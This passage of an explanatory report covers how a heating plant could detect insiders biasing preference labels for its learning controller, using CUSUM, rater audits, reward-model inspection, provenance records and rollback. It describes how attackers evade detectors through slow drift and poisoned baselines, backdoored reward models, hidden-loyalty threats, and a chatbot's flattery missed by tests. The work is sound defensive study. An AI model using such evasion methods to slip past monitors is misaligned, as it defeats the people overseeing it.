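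A better formula would not shorten these delays much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, says that in 1971 he proposed comparing detectors by their worst-case average delay, given a minimum average time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard. CUSUM can also be very fast when a change is obvious. In an example in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the data changed at observation 200 and it raised an alarm at observation 212. The plant has to wait longer because five gold items a week provide little evidence.

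### How rough the estimates are

The figures of 31 weeks and 12 years are first-order estimates, which are accurate only when false alarms are very rare. The rule for h is also cautious, because it guarantees a minimum average interval between false alarms. Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, use a closer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. Applying the same approach to the operator's right and wrong answers suggests that an h of 6.9 would produce a false alarm only about every 30,000 items. With twenty operators, the whole plant would have one false alarm about every six years.

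Most plants could tolerate more false alarms than that. If the plant lowered h to about 3.5, false alarms would occur about once every 1,000 items, or once every ten weeks across all twenty operators. The delay in detecting a doubled error rate would fall to about 60 items, or 12 weeks.

Lowering the threshold helps much less with the rise to 12%. If the threshold gave a false alarm every 1,000 items on average, the rise would set off an alarm after about 350 items on average, or 16 months. But an honest operator would also set off an alarm after an average of 1,000 items, so an alarm would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

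The calculation also assumes that the plant knows the operator's normal error rate and that the rate jumps to its new level at once. In slow drift, the first items after the change look almost normal and add little to the score, so detection takes longer. A CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling would detect a rise to 12% poorly, because the score would still tend to fall. The plant would need to run at least two versions of the test in parallel, one for large changes and one for small.

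### More gold items, or more people

The plant can collect evidence faster by giving each operator more gold items or by pooling all the operators' answers into one CUSUM. The table gives first-order detection delays with h = 6.9 and the test tuned to the change in each row.

| What changes | Gold items per week | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's error rate rises from 10% to 20% | 5, his own | 31 weeks |
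| The same | 10, his own | 16 weeks |
| One operator's error rate rises from 10% to 12% | 5, his own | 12.6 years |
| All twenty operators' rates rise from 10% to 12% | 100, pooled | 33 weeks |
| Six operators' rates rise from 10% to 20% | 100, pooled | 15 weeks |
| One operator's rate rises from 10% to 20% | 100, pooled | Nearly 10 years |

Doubling the number of gold items halves the delay but uses up a fifth of each operator's 50 weekly comparisons. Pooling works well when many operators change together but badly when only one does, because his extra errors raise the plant's overall rate from 10% to just 10.5%. A pooled alarm also doesn't show who is responsible. Running both individual and pooled tests would cover more cases but also produce more false alarms.

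All this depends on gold items, and nobody has trusted answers about boiler wear. The plant could instead apply CUSUM to the operators' choices. If an operator has chosen A in 70% of his trade-off comparisons for years, the plant could look for a fall to 10%. Each choice of B would then add 1.1 to his score, and seven in a row would raise an alarm in the second week. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 300 comparisons, or more than a year.

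This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it detects any change of opinion, including an honest one. For example, an operator who has just seen a cracked boiler tube may well start choosing B every time.

### Judging a detector by the harm it allows

Engineers usually compare detectors by how many attacks they catch at a given rate of false alarms. This comparison doesn't work if the attacker knows the detector and adapts to it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who never sets off an alarm. Under this assumption, every detector catches 0% of attacks.

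"Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems" proposes measuring how much harm an attacker can do without being detected. For each setting of a detector, it plots the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors produce false alarms equally often, the better one limits the attacker to a smaller deviation. The paper uses the time between false alarms instead of a percentage because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means little to staff who don't know how often the test runs or how rare attacks are.

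Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier research on attacks against physical processes and found that the vast majority of it used stateless tests. They compared stateless tests with CUSUM in three settings. In each, a model predicted a sensor's reading, and the detector examined the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

The first setting was a room-sized water treatment plant with a tank that could overflow. With a stateless test, attackers could spill a large amount of water undetected unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented any spill. False alarms that often would exhaust the staff of a real plant, so the result is better read as a comparison of the two tests than as a recommended threshold.

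The second setting used network traffic from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers, and CUSUM again limited undetected attacks more than the stateless test did. In the third setting, a simulated power grid, the stateless test performed better only at extremely low thresholds, which produced false alarms about every two seconds.

Stateful tests detect slow drift better than stateless ones because small deviations add up. The same small error can pass a stateless test indefinitely, while CUSUM (cumulative sum) limits the total error. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) compare how much damage an attacker could do without being detected by CUSUM and by a test that uses one measurement at a time. They note that the history of measurements is particularly useful against small, persistent attacks.

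Even a good detector may only delay the damage. When Urbina and colleagues tested attacks on the acidity of the water, an attacker could stay undetected by every detector and eventually make the water acidic enough to damage equipment. The best model lengthened the time this took from less than three minutes to more than five. Their results also assume that the attacker can't falsify all the sensors and commands, since someone who could would be able to make any process look normal.

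The heating plant could use the same measure, with extra cold starts per month as the harm. Like a detector, a limit on each person's share of the trade-off comparisons reduces the harm an undetected insider can do, but it causes no false alarms.

### Switching thresholds at random

A stricter threshold limits undetected harm but produces more false alarms. Anand and colleagues asked whether an operator could do better by switching at random between a strict threshold and a loose one. The answer depends on the shape of the curve that relates harm to the time between false alarms.

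Suppose a strict threshold gives a false alarm every 2 weeks and allows 1 unit of harm, while a loose threshold gives a false alarm every 10 weeks and allows 5 units. Using each half the time gives an average interval of 6 weeks and an average harm of 3 units. If a fixed threshold with a 6-week interval would allow 4 units, switching is better. This happens when the curve of harm against false-alarm interval is concave, meaning that harm rises quickly at first and then levels off. If the curve bends the other way, a fixed threshold is better. The benefit doesn't depend on surprising the attacker, who knows both thresholds in the model.

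For a common stateless test, Anand and colleagues found that the curve was concave in every case they plotted with an even number of sensors, but partly convex with one sensor. For CUSUM, they proved that the curve is concave under certain conditions, one of which is that harm rises in proportion to the threshold. They proved this proportionality for one way of tuning CUSUM and checked it numerically in an example of another.

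The gain may be smaller in practice than the theory suggests, because the comparison averages the intervals between false alarms. In the example, a plant that spent half its time at each setting would have a false alarm every 3.3 weeks on average, rather than every 6, because most would come from the strict setting. A plant with limited staff to investigate alarms should compare the number of alarms instead. The results also concern false sensor readings in linear systems, and the study included no tests on human labels.

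### Detectors that relearn what is normal

So far, we have assumed that the detector has an accurate baseline for normal behaviour. In practice, normal behaviour changes, so many detectors regularly retrain on recent data. An insider can then target the detector too, because the labels that bias the controller can also shift the detector's baseline.

Suppose an operator's error rate rises by four percentage points a year, for whatever reason. A detector that compares him with his first year finds a gap of about four points after one more year and eight after two. If it instead compares him with his average over the latest 12 months, the gap stays at about two points even as his error rate keeps rising.

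Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this problem in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, which studied a detector for Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic varies, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. It relearned these patterns each week. When an attacker had added misleading traffic during the previous week, the detector missed up to 24% of attacks, compared with 4% otherwise. When the attacker increased the extra traffic slowly, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks.

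In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence based on robust statistics, which reduce the influence of extreme values on what the detector learns. It made the poisoning considerably less effective. Robust statistics may help less with preference labels, because a label has only two possible values and neither is extreme.

### How far an attacker can move the baseline

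*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how much data an attacker needs to move a simple anomaly detector. The detector stores the average of past data and accepts any new point within a fixed distance of it, called the radius. It then uses accepted points to update the average. The attacker wants to move the average towards a point that the detector would originally have rejected.

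If the detector started with n points and keeps everything, moving the average by D radii takes at least

n(exp(D) − 1)

malicious points. If it keeps only a fixed number n of points, the effort is just nD in the case they solved exactly. With n at 1,000, a move of three radii takes about 19,000 points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. A long memory therefore protects the detector, just as a large archive of old labels protects the controller. But a detector that never drops old data also adapts very slowly to real changes.

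These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If he supplies only a share ν and the rest is honest, the average can never move further than

ν/(1 − ν)

radii in expectation, however long he continues. For a share of 5%, the limit is about 0.05 radii. For 30%, it is 0.43. Kloft and Laskov checked this on real web traffic and 20 known attacks on web servers. To make the detector accept them, an attacker would have needed to control between about 5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In simulations of two of the attacks, the predicted shares were close to the ones actually needed.

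This limit applies to the heating plant if it learns one baseline from all twenty operators, since each supplies only 5% of the labels and can hardly move it. If the plant instead learns a separate baseline from each operator's own recent labels, each operator supplies all the labels for his own baseline, and the limit disappears. Individual baselines are otherwise attractive because honest operators differ so much from one another, but a plant that uses them should avoid updating them automatically.

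The limit also depends on the detector continuing to accept honest data. Once the average has moved far enough to exclude some of it, the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the detector stop learning and return to an earlier, safe state when it starts rejecting too much normal data. In their tests, a 0.5% cap on false alarms worked without disrupting normal operation.

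### Why some industrial detectors resisted

Retraining doesn't always make a detector easy to mislead. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. They used data from a water treatment testbed and tried to hide ten recorded attacks by poisoning the retraining data.

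They could hide only four of the ten attacks, and only after making them smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the detector was hard to fool because physical laws connect the readings. For example, a false water level has to agree with the flow into the tank.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) later reported less encouraging results in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. They ran four attacks on a simulated chemical plant that reacted to the false readings as they arrived. Once the detector had been poisoned, all four attacks succeeded. Three raised no alarm, and the fourth raised one only just before the plant shut down. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, which few insiders would have. Lower thresholds and models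 that examined longer stretches of data made poisoning harder. Kravchik and colleagues also suggest running two detectors that examine stretches of different lengths, because an attacker would have to mislead both.

Preference labels lack the physical connections to other measurements that helped in the water plant, but the controller's behaviour has them. The heating plant could check whether the number of cold starts still fits the outdoor temperature, the demand for heat and the fuel used. This check would not reveal who had biased the labels, but an operator could not change its inputs by choosing a different label.

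### A sharp threshold in simulated robots

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) used four simulated walking or running robots to study how fast sensor readings must drift before a learning controller's monitor detects it. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and detectors checked for unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the speed readings for the remaining 700 steps.

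As the drift got faster, the detection rate jumped from near 0% to near 100% within a narrow range of speeds. This happened with three types of detector and with small and large prediction networks. The threshold speed varied roughly tenfold with the settings of one detector, and Hong could not predict it reliably from one robot to another. A plant would have to measure its own threshold, for instance by adding known drift to a copy of its data.

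These detectors compared each reading with a fixed reference, the 300 steps before the drift, so the result shows that slow drift can escape detection even when the detector does not relearn what is normal, at least for a while. Each run lasted only 1,000 steps, though, and the drift was still growing when it ended, so some of the drift that Hong counts as undetected might have set off an alarm in a longer run. The CUSUM example would show a similar jump if the plant looked only at the first year. By then it would usually have noticed an error rate of 20% but missed one of 12%.

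In Hong's experiments, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift, because the prediction errors wandered even when nothing was wrong. CUSUM assumes that normal data keep the same distribution. Operators' feedback may also break this assumption when shifts change or the weather turns cold, so a plant should try the test on several months of trusted records before relying on it.

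One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one level of drift, it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector had raised an alarm by then. The hopper was unstable anyway and fell about half the time with almost no drift. Still, a detector that needs weeks of evidence cannot replace fixed limits on what a controller may do to a boiler.

### The cost of a fixed reference

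A fixed reference is a set of labels that the plant has good reason to trust and doesn't update automatically. It could come from a period before a suspected insider had any motive to cheat, or from comparisons that several experienced people judged together. Its advantage is that someone who changes his labels a little each month moves steadily further from the reference, because he cannot change the reference too.

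But honest behaviour changes as well. Suppose the price of fuel doubles and honest support for A, the fuel-saving option, rises from 70% to 80%. A pooled CUSUM on the 100 weekly trade-off comparisons would raise an alarm in about three weeks, even though nobody had done anything wrong, and would keep doing so until someone changed the reference. The problem can be severe in industrial plants. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which two datasets from the same testbed differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer one.

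Building a new reference also takes time. To estimate an error rate of 10% to within two percentage points, the plant needs about 860 gold items. The twenty operators together would supply them in nine weeks, but one operator would take more than three years. After a major change, such as new boilers, the plant may have to rely on pooled tests until it has enough data on each person.

Comparing each operator with his colleagues avoids some false alarms, because a higher fuel price affects everyone. The comparison works less well if several operators collude.

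The plant could also keep two references. A recent one would adapt to new conditions and help detect sudden changes, while the fixed one would help detect slow ones. When only the fixed reference produces alarms, someone has to decide whether conditions have changed or the labels are wrong. If the plant then replaces the fixed reference, it should record the reason and keep the old one for later comparison. The engineer who manages the training data should not be able to replace it on his own, since doing so would erase the evidence of any drift he had caused.

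## Audits of raters, labels and trained models

A detector such as CUSUM needs a measurement to track, and audits provide one. The heating plant can audit its operators while they choose, its labels in storage, and its controller after training. Researchers designed most published audits of raters to find careless work, but bribed operators leave different traces from careless ones.

### Gold items

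In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a good gold item for preference data. They modelled a company that can check only a limited number of a rater's answers and pays a bonus if those answers look careful enough. They concluded that the right answer should be highly certain, since a "mistake" on a doubtful item may just be a difference in taste. The item should also look like ordinary work, so that raters don't make a special effort on it.

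Gold items were chosen with the help of a reward model, then tested on research participants hired through the website Prolific. The gold items revealed the raters' behaviour better than the usual survey check of telling people which answer to tick.

This is decent evidence that gold items work against carelessness. They are less useful against a bribed operator, because the comparisons he wants to influence have no certain answer. He could favour B only in comparisons about boiler wear and still get every routine gold item right.

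The plant could partly solve this by including comparisons in which one option is clearly worse. Suppose one option burns an extra tonne of fuel to avoid a single mild restart. Nearly every honest operator would reject it, whatever they think about boiler wear, so an operator who always chose the low-wear option would fail. A second comparison, in which one option saves a little fuel but causes heavy wear, would catch an operator who always saved fuel. These comparisons limit how extreme an operator's apparent views can be, but they don't test how the operator judges closer ones.

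Gold items take up working time, and someone has to keep the answers secret and replace items that operators start to recognise. A reward model used to choose gold items may supply wrong answers if false labels have already shifted it, so experienced people should set the plant's answers by hand.

### Repeated items

When no trusted answer exists, an auditor can show a rater the same comparison twice, some weeks apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking raters against themselves can work better than the usual practice of checking them against an expert. Careful people often disagree with an expert about preferences, so disagreement is weak evidence of low effort. In their model, a rater either judges an item carefully or chooses at random.

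Suppose careful operators agree with an expert on 70% of comparisons and repeat their own earlier choice on 90%. An operator who tosses a coin on one comparison in five would agree with the expert 66% of the time and repeat his own earlier choice about 76% of the time. An auditor would need about 830 expert-checked items, but only about 35 repeated ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting him with a 5% risk of falsely flagging a careful operator.

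A bribed operator who always chooses B would pass this consistency test perfectly, while honest people often do badly on it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In one, PRISM, annotators scored nearly identical items at least 15 points apart in 20% of the pairs examined. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

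In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent half had been more lenient, scoring prompts about 13 points lower on average than the consistent half. A filter meant to remove noise can therefore change what a model learns about harm.

The result doesn't show which set of judgements was better. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

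At the plant, filtering could remove honest operators and leave the dishonest ones. If the four dishonest operators always choose B and the sixteen honest ones choose A 70% of the time, A's expected share of the trade-off labels is 56%. If the plant then drops the seven least consistent operators, and all seven are honest, A's expected share falls to 48% and B becomes the majority choice.

Repeating an item with the options swapped also exposes a rater who always picks the one on the left, and repeating it with different wording exposes one who reacts to the phrasing. Neither reveals a rater who consistently applies the wrong criterion. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Interviews are a better way to find out how raters interpret a criterion.

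Written reasons allow one more consistency check. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, annotators explained each preference in writing. A language model, instructed not to decide the right answer itself, then checked whether each explanation supported the annotator's choice. Annotators saw an AI-written comparison of the responses only after submitting their own judgement, so they couldn't copy from it. The check should catch slips and muddled work, but not a dishonest choice with an invented reason.

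### Agreement between raters

If several operators judge the same comparison, an auditor can measure how often they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean poor work. If two honest operators each choose A 70% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 58% of comparisons. That is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is zero.

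An operator who always chooses B agrees with each honest colleague only 30% of the time. By the same standards as before, an auditor would need about 18 shared comparisons to notice the difference, which would take roughly four weeks to collect. Counting his votes for B would be quicker. But if he claims that he was given unusual cases, the auditor can test that claim by comparing his choices with those of colleagues who judged the same cases.

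Average agreement is almost useless for detecting collusion. If six of twenty operators always chose B, each of the six would agree with the other nineteen about 48% of the time, compared with about 49% for an honest operator. The auditor should compare pairs of operators instead. The six would agree with each other every time, while an honest pair would have about a 1 in 54,000 chance of agreeing on 20 comparisons in a row. People who trained together may also agree unusually often, so high agreement between two operators is only a reason to ask questions.

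Agreement can also be high because everyone has shifted in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that averaging doesn't remove a bias that raters share, for example from the same stressful working conditions. Shared conditions also mean that a large workforce provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation within a group, they are worth about

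N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 1,000 people in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, so the figure is only an illustration.

The paper proposes an audit for such shifts. The auditor looks for labels that drift during a working session or over months, and for several raters changing at once when the instructions or the model change. If the drift disappears after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions, the raters' state probably wasn't the cause. The audit would help the plant distinguish a tired night shift from one operator who has changed while the rest of his shift has not. It needs a timestamp and account name for every label, and it has no results yet.

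### Random assignment

If software distributes the trade-off comparisons at random, each operator judges a fair sample, so differences between operators come from their judgement and from chance rather than from which cases someone picked for them. Random assignment also makes it hard for one person to collect the comparisons he wants. The chance that a particular operator would receive 30 of a week's 100 comparisons is less than one in a trillion, so if that happened, the auditor should check the scheduling software first.

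The evidence for using a random draw is indirect. In simulations by Liu, Guo and Conitzer, a scheduler sometimes changed a model's safety judgements dramatically even though every rater answered truthfully. A random draw would take away that power, and it costs very little. But whoever runs the draw could repeat it until he liked the result, so the plant should record the random seed (the number that fixes the outcome) before each draw. A biased operator can still give false answers to the five comparisons he receives.

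### The risk to honest minorities

Gold items and agreement checks penalise raters who see things differently. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether this is a problem depends on the raters' role. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public.

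If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, it is fair to test them against the designers' own answers. Checking whether raters agree with each other makes sense for that role, and also when they provide evidence about facts, where careful people should converge. Neither check suits raters who represent a community's views or decide on its behalf, because their disagreement is part of what the company wanted to learn.

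Companies have differed on whether to screen raters by agreement. OpenAI said it was aligning its 2022 InstructGPT model to its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with them as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Anthropic, in the same year, let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It banned a few people for very poor work but didn't filter by agreement.

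Consistency checks partly answer the objection. They are fairer than agreement checks, since a dissenter who gives the same answer twice will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters shouldn't exclude an entire social group, although small effects remain possible. Removing them still changed nearly a fifth of the majority judgements in the data, so some people's views lost weight.

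Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and handling each according to its purpose. Whether a schedule kept the water hot enough is a factual question, so the plant can use gold items to check the answers. The company could set a policy on how much boiler wear to accept for a given fuel saving, in which case managers can overrule the operators but should say openly that they are doing so. If managers instead want to learn from the operators' experience of boiler damage, they need to hear from the three people who have seen cracked tubes, even if the other seventeen disagree.

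Tolerating dissent gives a bribed operator some cover, because he can claim to belong to the minority, but the plant can check when he first expressed that opinion. A view he has held since he joined is less suspicious than one he adopted in March.

### Auditing the stored labels

An auditor can also search the stored labels without starting from a particular person. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, July 2026) audited HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that several of the poisoning experiments drew on. Its training portion contains 160,800 comparisons.

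One audit matched each comparison with the 15 others whose prompts were most similar. A language model estimated how likely it was that the human had preferred the recorded response, then repeated the estimate 15 times, each time given one of these neighbours and its label. The audit flagged labels that became much less plausible, since these conflicted with how people had judged similar cases. It also flagged labels that became much more plausible, which the model had initially rated very implausible.

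The flagged group contained 8,500 comparisons, or 5.3% of the total. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each one against the neighbour that contradicted it most to determine whether either label was wrong. It marked the flagged record's label as wrong in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for records chosen at random.

The scoring took only 9.7 hours on one GPU. It also found labels that look reasonable alone but implausible beside similar cases. Filters that examined each record separately missed over 99% of these. Correcting or deleting the faulty records before training raised the model's accuracy on the full test set from 68.45% to 68.96%, but each version was trained only once.

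A language model decided which records were "at fault", and no new human raters checked its decisions. On the dataset's test set, Song and colleagues had two more models, from other companies, judge the same pairs. All three models agreed on 48% of the pairs. Gemini judged 191 labels to be wrong, and all three models agreed that 38 were wrong.

The disputed labels conflict with the rest of the data. The rankings of a model trained on all the data matched the rater's in 41% of the disputed comparisons, compared with 71% of the clean ones. Honest raters with a minority view could produce the same pattern.

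### Why a flagged label is poor evidence against a person

By Gemini's own standard, two-thirds of the flagged records were not at fault. A single flag is therefore almost no evidence about the person who gave the label, and a large number of flags is only slightly better evidence. The published percentages imply that the audit flags about 11% of faulty records and 4% of sound ones.

Suppose these rates held at the plant, where each operator gives 2,600 labels a year. An honest operator would collect about 137 flags. An operator who always chose B on his five weekly trade-off comparisons, even though he preferred A in 70% of them, would collect about 151. But an honest operator's total would typically vary by about 11 by chance, so an auditor who accused everyone with at least 151 flags would accuse about two of the nineteen honest operators and at most one dishonest one.

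Sorting the flags by subject as well as by person would help, because the dishonest operator's extra flags would all concern boiler wear. But honest operators disagree about boiler wear so often that many of their labels would also conflict with neighbouring labels. If several colluding operators gave B a majority, the audit would start flagging honest votes for A.

Song and colleagues say that their scores rank records but are not calibrated for classifying them. The plant could reasonably use the ranking to choose which comparisons to show to a second operator. Deleting every flagged comparison would be wasteful, since Gemini cleared 4,969 of the 8,344 that this approach removed from HH-RLHF.

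### Looking inside the reward model

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts labels held out of training. If those labels come from the same raters who labeled the training data, the test can't reveal a bias that the raters share. A reward model that had learned the bribed operators' preferences would score well when tested on more of their choices.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the reward model's internal activity instead. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, converts this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small classifier then learns which features appear when someone has altered an input to reverse the model's preference. The alterations were paraphrases, added phrases such as "this response is helpful and safe", and secret triggers.

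One of the four reward models tested had a backdoor because 10% of its training data was poisoned. On Anthropic's comparisons, the classifier recognised triggered inputs with 92.7% accuracy, against 54.3% for a classifier that used the untranslated activity. Its accuracy was also above 90% in nearly all the other tests. Suppressing the suspicious features restored the right preference in 95.1% of the triggered cases and kept it in 95.6% of the normal ones.

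These are good results, but the classifier learns from labelled examples of the manipulation, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger won't have at the start. The method also recognises altered inputs rather than biased reward models. If bribed operators have only raised the value that the plant's reward model assigns to sparing the boilers, the model will apply that value to every schedule, and the classifier will have nothing unusual to detect.

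### Comparing each version with a frozen one

The plant can also keep one old version of the controller unchanged and run it beside each new version on the same simulated nights.

Suppose the frozen version orders a cold start on 40 of 200 simulated nights, and the count rises by one each month. Each version looks almost the same as the last, but after a year the count is 52. The weather can't explain the increase, because the frozen version and the latest one faced the same nights.

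The *Rater State Bias* paper proposes a similar protocol for chatbots. It uses 200 fixed prompts in four groups of 50, with at least five answers to each prompt. Three groups concern emotional or safety matters, and the fourth contains neutral questions. If the answers change on sensitive prompts but not on neutral ones, a general change in style is less likely to be the cause. The plant could likewise include nights when fuel cost and boiler wear don't conflict. The protocol is another proposal without results, although companies such as Cursor already run fixed tests before each release.

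In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think a systematic political bias is relatively easy to find with standard tests, but that tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to find backdoors. A general preference for sparing the boilers is more like the political bias than a backdoor, so the comparison suits the plant's problem. But the comparison can't show why the controller changed. The fuel price may have fallen, or the operators may have learned something about the boilers.

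A fixed test also covers only what its designers thought of. OpenAI's release tests missed the flattery in ChatGPT because none of them measured it. The plant shouldn't score new versions of its controller by how well they match the operators' old choices, because a better controller would lose points for not repeating the operators' mistakes. On the HH-RLHF test set, three well-trained models disagreed with about 37% of the human labels overall, but with 73% to 83% of the labels that Gemini had marked as wrong.

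### Records and approvals

These audits are of little use if someone can alter the data afterwards. A provenance record can guard against this with *hashes*, short digital fingerprints that change whenever the underlying data change. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one. If an engineer edits a label from March, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next. He could hide the edit by recalculating all the later hashes, so the plant should send the latest hash each week to someone outside his control.

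Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks of this kind, storage that nobody can overwrite, and a log of every filter or change applied to the data. They also advise treating data from outside suppliers with extra suspicion. The plant's 52,000 labels a year would take up almost no space, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that recording every step of training would probably create major storage bottlenecks for large models.

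*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, gives similar advice for a more extreme threat, AI systems with a hidden loyalty to whoever tampered with them. It recommends that companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way, prevent anyone from swapping one model for another, and audit the finished model. Forethought suspects that the leading companies currently do only the audits.

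*Separation of duties* means that nobody controls both a step and the check on it. At the plant, different people should schedule the comparisons, keep the gold answers, manage the stored labels and release new versions. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that AI companies go further and divide the work on data filters so that no insider understands all of them. They acknowledge that this slows people down and leaves a few individuals with most of the knowledge. A small plant may not have enough staff even for the basic version.

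Two-person approval applies the same idea to single decisions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing datasets and filters and for deploying a new model. The bank frauds that CERT studied give it some indirect support, since few of those insiders are known to have worked with another insider. But the second person has to review each decision carefully, and someone who approves a new controller every week may soon stop reading what they sign.

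### Access and rollback

The attacks in Kansas and Maroochy showed why an organisation should promptly close accounts and collect equipment when someone leaves. These steps take little effort, but they don't remove a departed insider's old labels from the training data.

For those, the plant needs *rollback*, which means returning to a clean version and retraining without the suspect labels. It could practise by removing one operator's labels at a time and retraining the controller, which takes twenty extra training runs for twenty operators. The plant would then see how much each person's labels affect the number of cold starts, and have an idea of how much effect is normal before it has to investigate anyone.

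The exercise would work best on an operator acting alone. Suppose one of twenty operators always chooses B and the rest choose A 70% of the time. Removing his labels raises A's expected share from 66.5% to 70%, while removing an honest operator's labels lowers it slightly. If eight operators collude, removing any one of them raises A's expected share only from 42% to 44%, so most labels would still favor B. To find the group, the plant would have to remove several operators' labels together, and twenty operators can form more than a million groups.

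### Who checks the auditor

A manager could defeat many of these measures without labeling anything himself. He could pass the gold answers to a friend, replace the frozen version or dismiss the operators who disagree with him. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The bank cases support this concern, since managers' frauds lasted longer than those of other staff.

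The plant could give copies of the hashes, the gold answers, the frozen controller and its test nights to someone who doesn't report to that manager, such as an outside auditor or a member of the board. That person should also be able to rerun the audits without asking permission.

The organisation could also test its own checks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to see whether the filters still catch them. Forethought proposes contests in which one team poisons the data and another tries to find the damage, with the attackers getting more access each time they fail. Neither publication reports testing its recommended controls against an insider who biases feedback.

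The table shows how the audits apply to the heating plant. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above, because no experiment has compared all these measures.

| Audit | One careless rater | One biased rater | Several colluding raters | Manager who controls the audit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Good | Weak, unless some items cover the sensitive subject | Weak, for the same reason | None, since he can leak or change the answers | Tested on paid raters |
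| Repeated items | Good | None | None, and removing inconsistent raters can strengthen the group | None | Measured in existing rating data |
| Agreement between raters | Moderate | Good after several weeks | Poor for averages, better for pairs | Weak | Common practice, but not tested on insiders |
| Random assignment | Makes other checks fairer | Limits his share of sensitive items | Limits each person's share | None if he controls the draw | Indirect, from simulated schedulers |
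| Audit of stored labels | Moderate | Weak | Fails if the group has a majority | Weak | Tested, with language models as judges |
| Reward-model inspection | None | None for ordinary bias | None for ordinary bias | Weak | Tested on altered inputs |
| Comparison with a frozen version | Weak | Shows a change if it is large enough | Good at showing a change, but not its cause | Good only if someone else holds the frozen version | Similar tests in use, but not tested on insiders |
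| Provenance record | Shows which account to check | Allows removal of his labels | Allows removal once the group is known | Good if an outsider holds the hashes | Recommended only |
| Separation of duties and two-person approval | None | None for labels he gives himself | None for labels they give themselves | Moderate, unless he can overrule the others | Recommended only |
| Prompt withdrawal of access | Stops new labels | Stops new labels | Stops new labels | Works only if someone can remove his access too | Supported by real incidents |
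| Rollback | Removes most of the effect | Removes most of the effect | Works if the plant identifies the whole group | Works only if someone else keeps a clean copy | Recommended only |
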